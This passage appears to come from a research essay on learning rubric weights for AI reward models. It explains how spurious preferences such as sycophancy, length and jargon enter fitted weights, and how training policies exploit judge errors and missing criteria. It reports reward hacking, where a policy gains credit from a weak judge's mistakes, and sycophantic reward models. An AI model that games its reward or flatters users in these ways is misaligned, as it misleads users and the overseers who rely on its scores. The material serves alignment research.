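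Scoring each response by the pessimistic end of its distribution also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.4% for the better of the two cautious models. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These were neural reward models, but the same warning applies to a rubric when designers combine labels from raters who had different instructions.

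### Pooled, group and individual weights

If the data identify the raters, designers can fit separate weights for groups or individuals, but each fit then has less data. Suppose 100 people each judge ten pairs of responses that differ only in how detailed they are, and 60 people give detail a weight of +1 while 40 give it −3.

| Weight fitted to | Pairs | Expected weight on detail | Standard error |
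|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| The 60 who like detail | 600 | +1.00 | 0.09 |
| The 40 who dislike it | 400 | −3.00 | 0.24 |
| One person who likes it | 10 | +1.00 | 0.71 |

The pooled weight is the least useful of these estimates, although it is the most precise. With this much data, two groups are easy to tell apart if somebody knows how to divide the raters. Ten pairs are far too few to estimate an individual's weight. The last row's 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, and a person whose true weight is −3 has a 61% chance of never choosing the detailed answer, in which case a fit without a penalty gives minus infinity. A real rubric also has more than one criterion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, had only about three usable pairs per person for a dozen criteria.

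A common statistical solution is to start each person from the group's weight and move towards their own choices as the evidence grows. If people's true weights vary around the group's with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and a person's own estimate has a standard error of $s$, the best mixture gives their own estimate a share of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and choices near 50–50, this is about 24% after five pairs, 56% after 20 and 86% after 100. A new user gets the group's weights, and someone with unusual tastes has to make many choices before the reward reflects those tastes.

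Most work on personal rubrics changes the criteria instead of fitting weights. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that derives a separate list of criteria from each user's history and weights them equally. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, uses personal weights, but it assigns them to invented users for each type of problem, so it doesn't show how many of a person's choices it would take to learn them.

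People's preferences also change. In *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), which concerns what an assistant should remember about its users, personal criteria lowered the result by 4.4 percentage points for a group whose preferences changed often. The suggested explanation is that these preferences changed faster than reliable evidence could build up. In *iRULER* (2026), people write their own criteria, try them on real pieces of writing and revise them. They tend to add and split criteria as they go, so any weights fitted to their earlier choices would be out of date.

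More data wouldn't settle whose view should prevail. A pooled fit gives the most influence to whoever judges the most pairs. If the 40 people who dislike detail each judged three times as many pairs as the others, the pooled weight would fall from −0.17 to −0.97 even if nobody changed their mind. Counting each person equally would correct this imbalance, but it wouldn't help low-income students who are a minority among the raters.

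Group weights at least show where the groups disagree, so designers can decide openly how to combine the weights. They might average them, protect the group that stands to lose most, or use different weights for patients and doctors. Individual weights let each user's view prevail, which seems right for detail or tone but wrong for a criterion such as "recommends a dangerous dose", where designers have good reason to overrule a user who doesn't mind.

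Pooling can also overrule people who have thought carefully about a case. Kitch and Shah used their isotonic function as a shared standard for the ICLR reviews, replacing each reviewer's overall rating with the one the function predicted from that reviewer's criterion scores. In a simplified model of the conference, this changed about 16% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. They treat differences between reviewers mainly as unfairness, since a paper's acceptance shouldn't depend on which reviewer it gets. But they accept that a reviewer may have a valid reason for a rating that the three criteria don't capture, and replacing the rating discards that reason along with the reviewer's quirks.

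## How spurious preferences enter the weights

Raters can share a preference that hardly any of them would defend, unlike the raters who disagreed about detail, who could each defend their own view. In the medical assistant's data, for example, raters might keep choosing answers that compliment the user, giving a criterion for compliments a fitted weight of 0.5. This could happen in two different ways.

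The raters may really like compliments, even though they would say, if asked, that a medical assistant shouldn't earn points for them. With this unwanted taste, an answer that adds a compliment beats an otherwise identical answer $\sigma(0.5)$ = 62% of the time, and the weight of 0.5 describes the raters accurately. Alternatively, the raters may not care about compliments, and the answers with compliments happened to be better in some other way that the rubric leaves out or the judge scores badly. With this misplaced credit, the answer with the compliment wins only half of the otherwise identical pairs, and the weight of 0.5 is a mistake.

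A fitted weight looks the same whether it comes from misplaced credit or from an unwanted taste among the raters, but the remedies differ. A more complete rubric, a better judge or a wider range of responses can remove misplaced credit. For an unwanted taste, these changes only make the measurement more precise, so somebody has to decide to overrule the raters. Collecting more pairs of the same kind fixes neither problem, because it only narrows the margin of error around the same weight.

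### Labels that reflect an unwanted taste

The usual example of a spurious preference is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that people are more likely to prefer a response if it matches the user's views, and that both people and neural reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic responses.

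Fitted rubric weights can show the same pattern. Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to Gemma's rankings and found a positive weight on sycophancy, although the constitution behind those rankings discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. They report the signs of the weights but not the sizes, so it's hard to say how large Gemma's positive weight was, or whether it would still be positive in a second sample of rankings.

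The rankings most relevant to this weight are of feedback on poems and mathematical solutions. Gemma saw each of 100 texts twice, once from a user who said they liked it and once from one who said they disliked it. For each version, Gemma wrote five pieces of feedback, one justifying each rating from 1 to 5, and then ranked them. A positive weight means that, with the other criteria held fixed, Gemma tended to rank feedback higher when it leaned towards the user's opinion.

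A positive weight on sycophancy may mean that the labels favor sycophancy, but it could also arise if the fit attributes a preference for tough feedback to sycophancy. Suppose Gemma normally rates a poem 4 out of 5 but, with the constitution in its prompt, ranks tougher feedback higher. If the user dislikes the poem, ratings of 1, 2 and 3 all move from 4 towards the user's opinion and count as sycophantic. If the user likes it, only a rating of 5 does. Tough feedback would then count as sycophantic more often than generous feedback, so sycophancy could get a positive weight even if the rankings took no account of the user's opinion. Including criteria for harsh and soft feedback in the fit would reduce this effect but not eliminate it.

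It is also risky to infer a preference in the labels from a finished model's behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Its three benchmarks cover giving up a correct answer under pressure, echoing the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. After instruction tuning, which uses example replies and comes before any training on preference pairs, sycophancy was already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

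This doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues, since raters can favour agreement even if the model has already learned to agree. All three models were also trained directly on the preference pairs, without fitting a reward first, so the results don't show what a fitted reward would have favoured. But they suggest that a language model that is already sycophantic after instruction tuning may also favour agreement when it ranks responses to produce preference labels.

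### What people reward and what they say they want

Raters have other unwanted tastes besides flattery. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want with what they reward, using a public dataset called PRISM. The 1,396 people in PRISM first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then scored responses from up to four models to the same prompt, from 1 to 100.

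Some features that the survey never asked about had clear effects. A response one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusal language took away 2.14. These effects were modest compared with the gap between a person's highest and lowest scores for the same prompt, which was typically about 52 points. But they were at least as strong as the effects of the text features the researchers had chosen to represent the qualities in the survey.

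The preference for longer answers isn't necessarily unwanted. The median response in PRISM had only 57 words, so a longer one may contain more useful information. People also seem partly aware of this preference. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their scores, even when the comments came from earlier conversations. How people rated the seven general qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length. Designers who want to know whether raters endorse the weight on length would therefore learn more by asking about length than about helpfulness.

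Raters' explanations of their choices can miss the influence of style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that annotators, who were instructed to focus on substance, rarely mentioned style (5.9%) or sycophantic factors (1.4%) in their written reasons. The paper credits the instructions, which may well have helped. But a rater who picks a long answer because it feels thorough will give thoroughness as the reason and leave out length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people's reasons reflected the qualities they perceived in a response more than its measurable features. The low percentages therefore don't establish that style rarely affected the annotators' choices.

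Not every dataset shows a strong preference for length. In the pairs that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length alone hardly separates the two. A weight on length therefore describes how one group of raters, given particular instructions, judged a particular set of responses, and there's no reason to expect the same weight elsewhere.

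### A criterion that the rubric leaves out

Misplaced credit is easiest to see when the rubric omits what raters care about. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 2, but the rubric scores only detail. Each pair has exactly one accurate answer and exactly one detailed answer, and in 80% of pairs they are the same answer.

The accurate answer wins with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, so the detailed answer wins with probability

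$$0.8 \times 0.881 + 0.2 \times 0.119 = 0.728$$

The fitted weight on detail is the log-odds of 0.728, $\ln(0.728/0.272) = 0.99$, although its true weight is 0. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.07, so anyone reading the output would confidently conclude that raters value detail.

The size of the mistake depends on how often the two qualities coincide. Detail would get a weight of 0 if the more detailed answer were the accurate one in half the pairs, and a weight of 2 if it were the accurate one in every pair. Adding accuracy to the rubric, and scoring it correctly, fixes the problem. In 20% of pairs the accurate answer is the less detailed one, and those pairs show that raters follow accuracy, so the fit moves towards a weight of 2 for accuracy and 0 for detail.

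Omitting a criterion can also make a real preference look weaker. If raters' true weights are 1 for detail and 2 for accuracy, and the more detailed answer is the accurate one in exactly half the pairs, the detailed answer wins $(\sigma(3) + \sigma(-1))/2$ = 61% of the time. A model fitted without accuracy therefore gives detail a weight of only 0.45. Without that criterion, choices that depend on accuracy look inconsistent, and inconsistent choices produce smaller weights.

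Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) give a real example from university admissions in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. They fitted a linear model to predict the scores, from 4 to 20, that admissions officers had given 1,112 applications to a master's programme. The model's main inputs were text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a document says. They then changed only the signs of gender in each application, such as names and pronouns.

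The model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower, on average, than the female version. Models with more information about applicants' past performance showed virtually no such gap. This suggests that the gap arose because gender was a proxy for something relevant that the embeddings missed, not because the officers were biased against men.

Isley and colleagues derive a formula for effects of this kind, and it applies directly to a rubric. If changing some feature of a response raises the score on criterion $k$ by an average of $c_k$, the fitted reward changes by

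$$\sum_k w_k c_k$$

A rubric can reward flattery without having a criterion for it. Suppose that adding a compliment raises the judge's score for friendliness by 0.4 and its score for attention to the user's situation by 0.2. If these criteria have weights of 0.5 and 0.6, the compliment adds 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 to the total score. This is hard to notice from the list of criteria, since both sound reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) notes the same possibility in its own experiments, where some grading rubrics emphasise a single value, such as analytical thoroughness. None of the rubrics mentions sycophancy, but it may still arise as a side effect of giving that value too much weight.

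Unwanted preferences can also reach the weights through correlated features. Isley and colleagues added a known bias to the admissions scores by raising men's and lowering women's. The model had no explicit input for gender, but the embeddings encoded it so well that the model inherited about 91% of the added gap. A rubric's criteria usually carry much less information about a given bias than a thousand-number embedding does, which is one reason to hope that fitted rubrics will inherit less. Gaebler and colleagues later tested this with gender-biased labels.

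It can be very hard to tell whether a spurious preference comes from biased decisions in the training data or from missing information. Amazon built an internal hiring algorithm that penalised résumés containing terms such as "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most people blamed biased hiring decisions in the training data. Isley and colleagues point out that a model could behave the same way if it lacked job-relevant information that was correlated with gender. The two explanations could both be partly true.

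### A criterion that the judge scores badly

Including the right criterion isn't enough if the judge can't score it well. Suppose we fit people's overall ratings with a linear regression. The true weights per standard deviation are 2 for accuracy and 0 for detail, and the two criteria have a correlation of 0.5. The judge scores detail perfectly, but its accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of their variance reflects real differences in accuracy and 40% is random error.

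If $w$ is the true weight on accuracy, $q$ is the reliability of its scores and $\rho$ is the correlation, a large dataset gives these weights:

$$\hat w_{\text{accuracy}} = \frac{w\,q\,(1-\rho^2)}{1 - q\rho^2}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{detail}} = \frac{w\,\rho\,(1-q)}{1 - q\rho^2}$$

For a reliability of 0.6, they come to 1.06 for accuracy and 0.47 for detail. Here are the results for some other values.

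| Reliability of accuracy scores | Weight on accuracy | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The regression gives weight to detail because detail helps predict accuracy that the judge missed. When the judge wrongly gives a detailed answer a low accuracy score, the detail is evidence that the answer may be accurate after all. At a reliability of 0.4, accuracy and detail appear equally important, although people care only about accuracy. At a reliability of zero, the judge's accuracy scores are useless, and the result is the same as if the rubric omitted accuracy.

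Judging errors shrink a criterion's own weight, as in the earlier example of a judge who picked the wrong answer in a quarter of pairs. Errors can also shift the lost weight from criteria that are hard to judge to correlated ones that are easy to judge. A program can count words and headings without error, but checking a drug dose takes medical knowledge. Surface features can therefore easily gain weight that should go to substance.

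This makes some published weights hard to interpret. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, headings and length had larger weights than the relevance of the assistant's memories. The participants may have cared more about headings and length, but relevance is also the hardest of the three to score, so the weights of other criteria may include part of its effect.

Random mistakes by the raters shrink all the weights by roughly the same proportion, so they do less harm than random mistakes by the judge. A ridge penalty also shifts some credit between correlated criteria, but that effect fades as the dataset grows. The judge's errors distort the weights no matter how many pairs there are.

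A judge's errors may also be systematic. If the judge mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, it will give high accuracy scores to confident wrong answers, and the weight on accuracy will partly reward sounding sure. This is harder to spot than a suspicious weight on headings, because the designers hoped for a large weight on accuracy.

### Comparisons that cover too little

Correlation between criteria by itself only makes the weights less precise, as in the earlier example of accuracy and citations. It does more harm when a criterion is missing or noisy, because some of that criterion's weight then shifts to the criteria correlated with it. Those correlations depend heavily on the choice of responses to compare.

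Even sensible data cleaning can create spurious preferences. Suppose there are four equally common types of answer: accurate and detailed, accurate only, detailed only, and neither. Raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 2, and the rubric scores only detail. If raters compare all four types equally often, accuracy and detail are unrelated, and detail correctly gets a weight of 0.

Now suppose the developers discard the answers that are neither accurate nor detailed, to save the raters' time. Among the remaining three types, accuracy and detail have a correlation of −0.5, because an answer that lacks one must have the other. Pairs that differ in detail now come in two equally common kinds. In the first, both answers are accurate, and the detailed one wins half the time. In the second, only the answer without detail is accurate, and the detailed one wins 12% of the time. Overall,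 the detailed answer wins 31% of these pairs, so the fitted reward gives detail a weight of −0.80, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

The mix of models in the preference data can also produce spurious weights. If many pairs compare a strong model with a weak one, and the strong model uses headings more often, headings will predict the winner. If the rubric scores accuracy imperfectly, the learned weight on headings will partly reflect the other things the strong model does better.

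In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found traces of something similar in neural reward models. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical a response was of that model's writing compared with the others', and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some of the language models' styles. Fein and colleagues suspect that the preference data taught the reward models to recognise familiar styles. This is plausible, but the correlations could also arise because some styles go with better answers.

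Researchers sometimes have to vary responses deliberately. Gaebler and colleagues found that sampling a model repeatedly often produced very similar responses, so they told it to write responses with particular properties. This provides the variation needed to estimate the weights, but the instructions then determine which properties appear together. If a request for a low rating also produces colder and more specific feedback, the fit may attribute the rating's effect to coldness and specificity, or attribute their effects to the rating.

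These correlations hold only for responses like those in the data. The weight of 0.99 on detail, for instance, predicts choices well as long as 80% of detailed answers are the accurate ones. If a policy then learns to add detail to everything, including its wrong answers, detail no longer indicates accuracy, but its weight stays at 0.99. By contrast, raters with an unwanted taste, such as a liking for compliments, will probably keep it when the policy changes.

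### Changing one feature at a time

To find out whether people favour a feature, you can change that feature and hold everything else as constant as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten and any side effects would roughly cancel. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

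They gave the same pairs to four neural reward models and to three general language models acting as evaluators. None of these used separate criteria, so the results don't measure rubric weights. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. If anything, that understates the problem, because people leaned slightly against these features while the reward model favoured them.

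The features differ in ways the averages don't show. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. In pairs where only one response used list formatting, people had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If formatting were a rubric's only criterion, its weight learned from such pairs would be $\ln(65.5/34.5) = 0.64$. The weight for jargon, as the only criterion, would be 0.18.

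When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the features, the correlation between formatting and people's choices went up, while the correlation for jargon went down. So people apparently do like lists, and the designers have to decide whether that is an unwanted taste or a reasonable wish for answers that are easy to scan. Jargon seems to have been credited for choices people made for another reason, perhaps because answers with technical terms were often the more expert ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the correlations may also have changed because people notice a feature more when it is the main difference between two answers. With 100 pairs per feature, none of these estimates is very precise.

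Reward models trained on such data favoured jargon much more than people did. Their choices disagreed with the human majority more than half the time for both jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% of pairs for formatting. The training data favoured jargon only slightly, yet the reward models learned a strong preference for it. A rubric with a handful of weights has less room to exaggerate a small pattern, although nobody has run the same test on one.

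The sycophancy results challenge the idea that people like flattery. People chose the more sycophantic of two answers only about half the time, which implies a weight near zero. The three language models used as evaluators (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models) chose it 75% to 85% of the time. At 80%, the fitted weight would be $\ln(80/20) = 1.39$. This suggests that replacing human raters with language models could create a large sycophancy weight that human choices wouldn't.

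There are two good reasons not to treat this as a refutation of Sharma and colleagues, though. First, the rewritten answers can be comically fawning. One tells a user who asked about the benefits of exercise that they are "absolutely right to ask" and praises their insightful question. People may see through that and still favour a subtler response that takes their side. Second, the users in these tests were imaginary, and it's easier to resist flattery aimed at somebody else.

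Fein and colleagues tested agreement more directly, with questions that have a correct answer. They took five neural reward models and kept only the questions on which each gave the correct option its highest reward. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often each model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
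|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The first column of figures should be zero, since each model had already picked the correct option when the user made no suggestion. In the last column, agreeing with the user is the right behavior, so agreement is difficult to handle with a single weight. If the users in a dataset are usually right, agreeing with them predicts good answers, and if the rubric scores correctness imperfectly, some of the weight that belongs to correctness will go to agreement.

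The three Skywork models went through the same training pipeline but started from different language models, and their error rates range from 24% to 43%. The preference labels alone can't explain that difference, so part of the bias must come from the model that reads the responses, which is the judge in a fitted rubric.

Fein and colleagues also tested length, using school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, and then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models picked it less often, and sometimes picked a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length and seem to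 have overcorrected, so a negative weight on length can also be spurious.

The results on uncertainty are more worrying for applications such as a medical assistant. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the one stated without hedging. If preference labels or a judge's scores contain the same bias, the fit will give too little weight to honest caveats, and might even penalise them. Results also differed by 2% to 28% depending on where the correct answer appeared among the options. If the judge for a correctness criterion had the same position bias, its scores would contain the same error, and the fitted weights would not reveal it.

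## How training exploits wrong weights

A wrong weight does harm only if it changes what the policy learns to write. Whether it does depends partly on the size of the error and partly on how hard it is for the policy to improve on each criterion, so a large error can be harmless while a smaller one seriously harms the assistant's writing.

### When a weight error matters

Suppose the medical assistant's answers are already long enough, so its designers would endorse a weight of 2 on accuracy and −0.2 on detail. The weights fitted to the raters' choices are instead 2 and 0.6, because the fit attributes some of accuracy's effect to detail. Training can change the answers only by a limited amount, which we can measure in units of effort. Raising accuracy by one point takes 4 units, raising detail by one point takes 1, and the policy has 4 units available.

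| Use of the effort | Accuracy gained | Detail gained | Measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on accuracy | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Half on each | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| All on detail | 0 | 4 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

The policy gets the most reward by spending everything on detail, which leaves the answers worse than they were before training.

Training favors the criterion that earns more reward per unit of effort, and here accuracy earns 2/4 = 0.5 while detail earns 0.6. A fitted weight of 0.4 on detail would also have the wrong sign, but it would do no harm, because accuracy would still earn more per unit of effort. Training switches from accuracy to detail when the weight on detail passes 0.5, so sampling error can decide the outcome. In the earlier worked example, 100 pairs gave the weight on detail a standard error of 0.20. If the fitted weight averages 0.4 with that standard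 error, about 31% of datasets will put it above 0.5 and produce an assistant that learns nothing about accuracy.

The result is all or nothing because each point costs the same however many the policy already has. A different kind of limit is more forgiving. Let the limit apply to the squared length of the change, so that (change in accuracy)² + (change in detail)² can't exceed some fixed number. The policy then gets the most reward by changing the two scores in proportion to their weights. If $v$ is the list of true weights and $w$ the list of fitted ones, the share of the attainable gain that it achieves is the cosine of the angle between them:

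$$\frac{\sum_k v_k w_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}} = \frac{2 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 0.6}{2.01 \times 2.09} = 0.92$$

The same error now causes a loss of only about 8%. Economists use the same cosine to judge how well a performance measure matches what an employer values. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) calls the mismatch distortion, and treats distortion and risk as the two properties that determine how useful a measure is.

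The second example changed the shape of the limit and also made accuracy and detail equally easy to improve. This table separates the two changes, showing the true value achieved as a share of the best attainable.

| Limit on | Accuracy and detail cost the same | Accuracy costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 100% | −40% |
| Squared effort | 92% | 31% |

Most of the loss comes from the difference in how much effort it takes to improve each criterion. If the criteria took equal effort to improve, even the strict limit on total effort would cause no loss, because accuracy has the larger weight.

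The KL penalty from the first section works much like the squared limit. If the starting policy's scores are roughly normal and independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_k$, then shifting their averages by $\delta_k$ has a KL cost of

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{\delta_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Training can therefore change a criterion with little KL penalty if the starting policy's answers already vary a lot on it. If detail varies four times as much as accuracy, the 31% cell applies under the KL penalty. Raising $\beta$ shrinks the shift without changing its direction, so the share stays at 31%.

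In this simple model, the true value keeps rising as long as the cosine is positive, but real scores have ceilings. Once every answer is as accurate as the policy can make it, the policy can increase the measured reward only by adding detail. Each further point of detail raises the measured reward by 0.6 and lowers the true value by 0.2. Quality can therefore improve at first and then decline, even though the measured reward rises throughout.

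Testing the weights on fixed pairs would reveal little of this. If accuracy and detail scores are independent and normal with equal spread, the fitted weights pick the truly better of two random answers 88% of the time, but random pairs rarely include the high-reward answers that training favours. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue from a theoretical analysis that errors matter most among these high-reward answers, and that over-optimisation happens mainly because the reward fails to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones.

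### Paying for only part of the job

The effort budget comes from an older problem in economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the central version of the model, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so time spent on one task takes time away from the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

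In their home-building example, a contractor's punctuality is measurable, but courtesy and care are not, and the job is worthless without them. The best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any such bonus would draw all the effort away from care. This result assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the owner asks.

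If the cost of effort has a more general form, the best bonus needn't be zero. Take one measured task and one unmeasured one, with marginal values to the employer of $B_1$ and $B_2$. When the measurement is exact and the worker does some of each task, the best weight on the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

When a rubric leaves something out, the intended weights may not be the best training weights, because effort on a scored criterion can displace effort on an unscored one. The amount displaced depends on the worker's cost function. For example, caveats might be worth 3 and accuracy 5, in a rubric that scores only caveats. If each unit of effort added to caveats displaces 0.4 units from accuracy, the best weight on caveats is 3 − 5 × 0.4 = 1. If it displaces 0.8 units, the best weight is −1. If caveats and accuracy are easier to learn together, effort on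 caveats increases effort on accuracy, and the best weight on caveats is above 3.

The comparison is loose, because a language model doesn't get tired. But some behaviours take far more training than others, roughly as some tasks take a worker more effort, and a model's accuracy before training resembles the work a contractor does without a bonus. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom mention Baker's work on accounting systems that give the wrong weights to different contributions to profit. In that case, the employer does best to weaken the incentives, which in training would mean optimising less.

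Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a harsher result about missing criteria. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs, and an AI system maximises a reward that includes only some of the attributes. If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower it a little further, use the freed resources to raise an included attribute, and get more reward.

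Their main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns on each attribute can satisfy the first condition. Under these conditions, people's welfare can rise with the reward at first, but it eventually falls below any given level.

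Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. If each starts at 5, the total value is 20. Rewarding only revenue and engagement raises each to 7.07 and drives the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1, a loss of 29%. The loss is limited because the constraint is on squares, so pushing an attribute below zero would leave less room for the others.

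Neither theorem covers a rubric that includes every relevant criterion but weights some of them wrongly. Both also assume that more of each attribute is always better, which isn't true of detail in our example. The model fits the example only if we treat the −0.2 as the loss of something the rubric doesn't mention, such as brevity.

A small weight error can do severe damage when the policy can collect the misplaced reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose final goal is worth a large reward $M$, and a reward function that wrongly gives $M/20$ for each step spent at a useful intermediate stage. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If a full round takes 100 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of $M/100$ per step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns $M/20$,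 so the agent never finishes. A rubric that scores each answer once is less exposed to this problem, but one that scores every step of a long task could have it too.

### Three sources of undeserved reward

A response can earn reward it doesn't deserve because the weights are wrong, the rubric lacks a criterion, or the judge made a mistake. These faults can look alike in a training curve, but different tests reveal them.

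| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | Detail has a weight of 0.6 instead of −0.2 | Apply the intended weights to the same verdicts |
| Missing criterion | No criterion penalises irrelevant advice | Compare the responses without the rubric |
| Judge error | The judge credits a dose that the answer never gives | Have a better judge apply the same rubric |

The tests overlap somewhat, since wrong weights can also cause the policy to lose a comparison made without the rubric. The best-known experiments mostly concern the last two rows.

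### How a policy learns the judge's mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. The criteria and weights came from RubricHub, a large dataset of automatically generated rubrics. Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference in scores had to come from the judge.

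Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the credit the policory had just begun to receive on new criteria and calculated what share of it, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

Before training, GPT-4o mini seemed a tolerable judge. On the starting model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly passed 10.3%. We can't compare the 10.3% directly with the 65%, which counts only new credit rather than all criteria. But together they show why a judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is safe to use as a training reward: the policy learns whatever gets credit, and mistaken credit is often easier to get.

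The damage also appeared on HealthBench, where the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 of these mistaken credits. In 36% of cases, the judge passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the answer implied but never stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions. A criterion that asks for "the drug, the dose and the reason" together is therefore prone to mistaken credit with either judge.

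They also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap's movements correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's scores reached theirs. The weak judge's reward kept rising, so it gave no reason to stop training.

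### When the rubric rewards mentioning things

Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to answers from the untrained model. When the panel's three models saw the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

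In ratings made without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality rating fell by 1.02.

The rubrics help explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something undesirable is absent. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6% of the containment criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers got longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

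A rough calculation suggests that this is mainly a fault in the list of criteria rather than in the weights. Containment criteria gained 14.9 points and the others lost 2.0, so the trained answers would still score higher unless the second group had more than 7.45 times the weight of the first, or about 88% of the total. No designer would choose such a weighting for these criteria, which don't capture most of what the panel disliked. The calculation treats each group as a block and covers only answers from one kind of training, so it doesn't show what a policy trained with different weights would have written.

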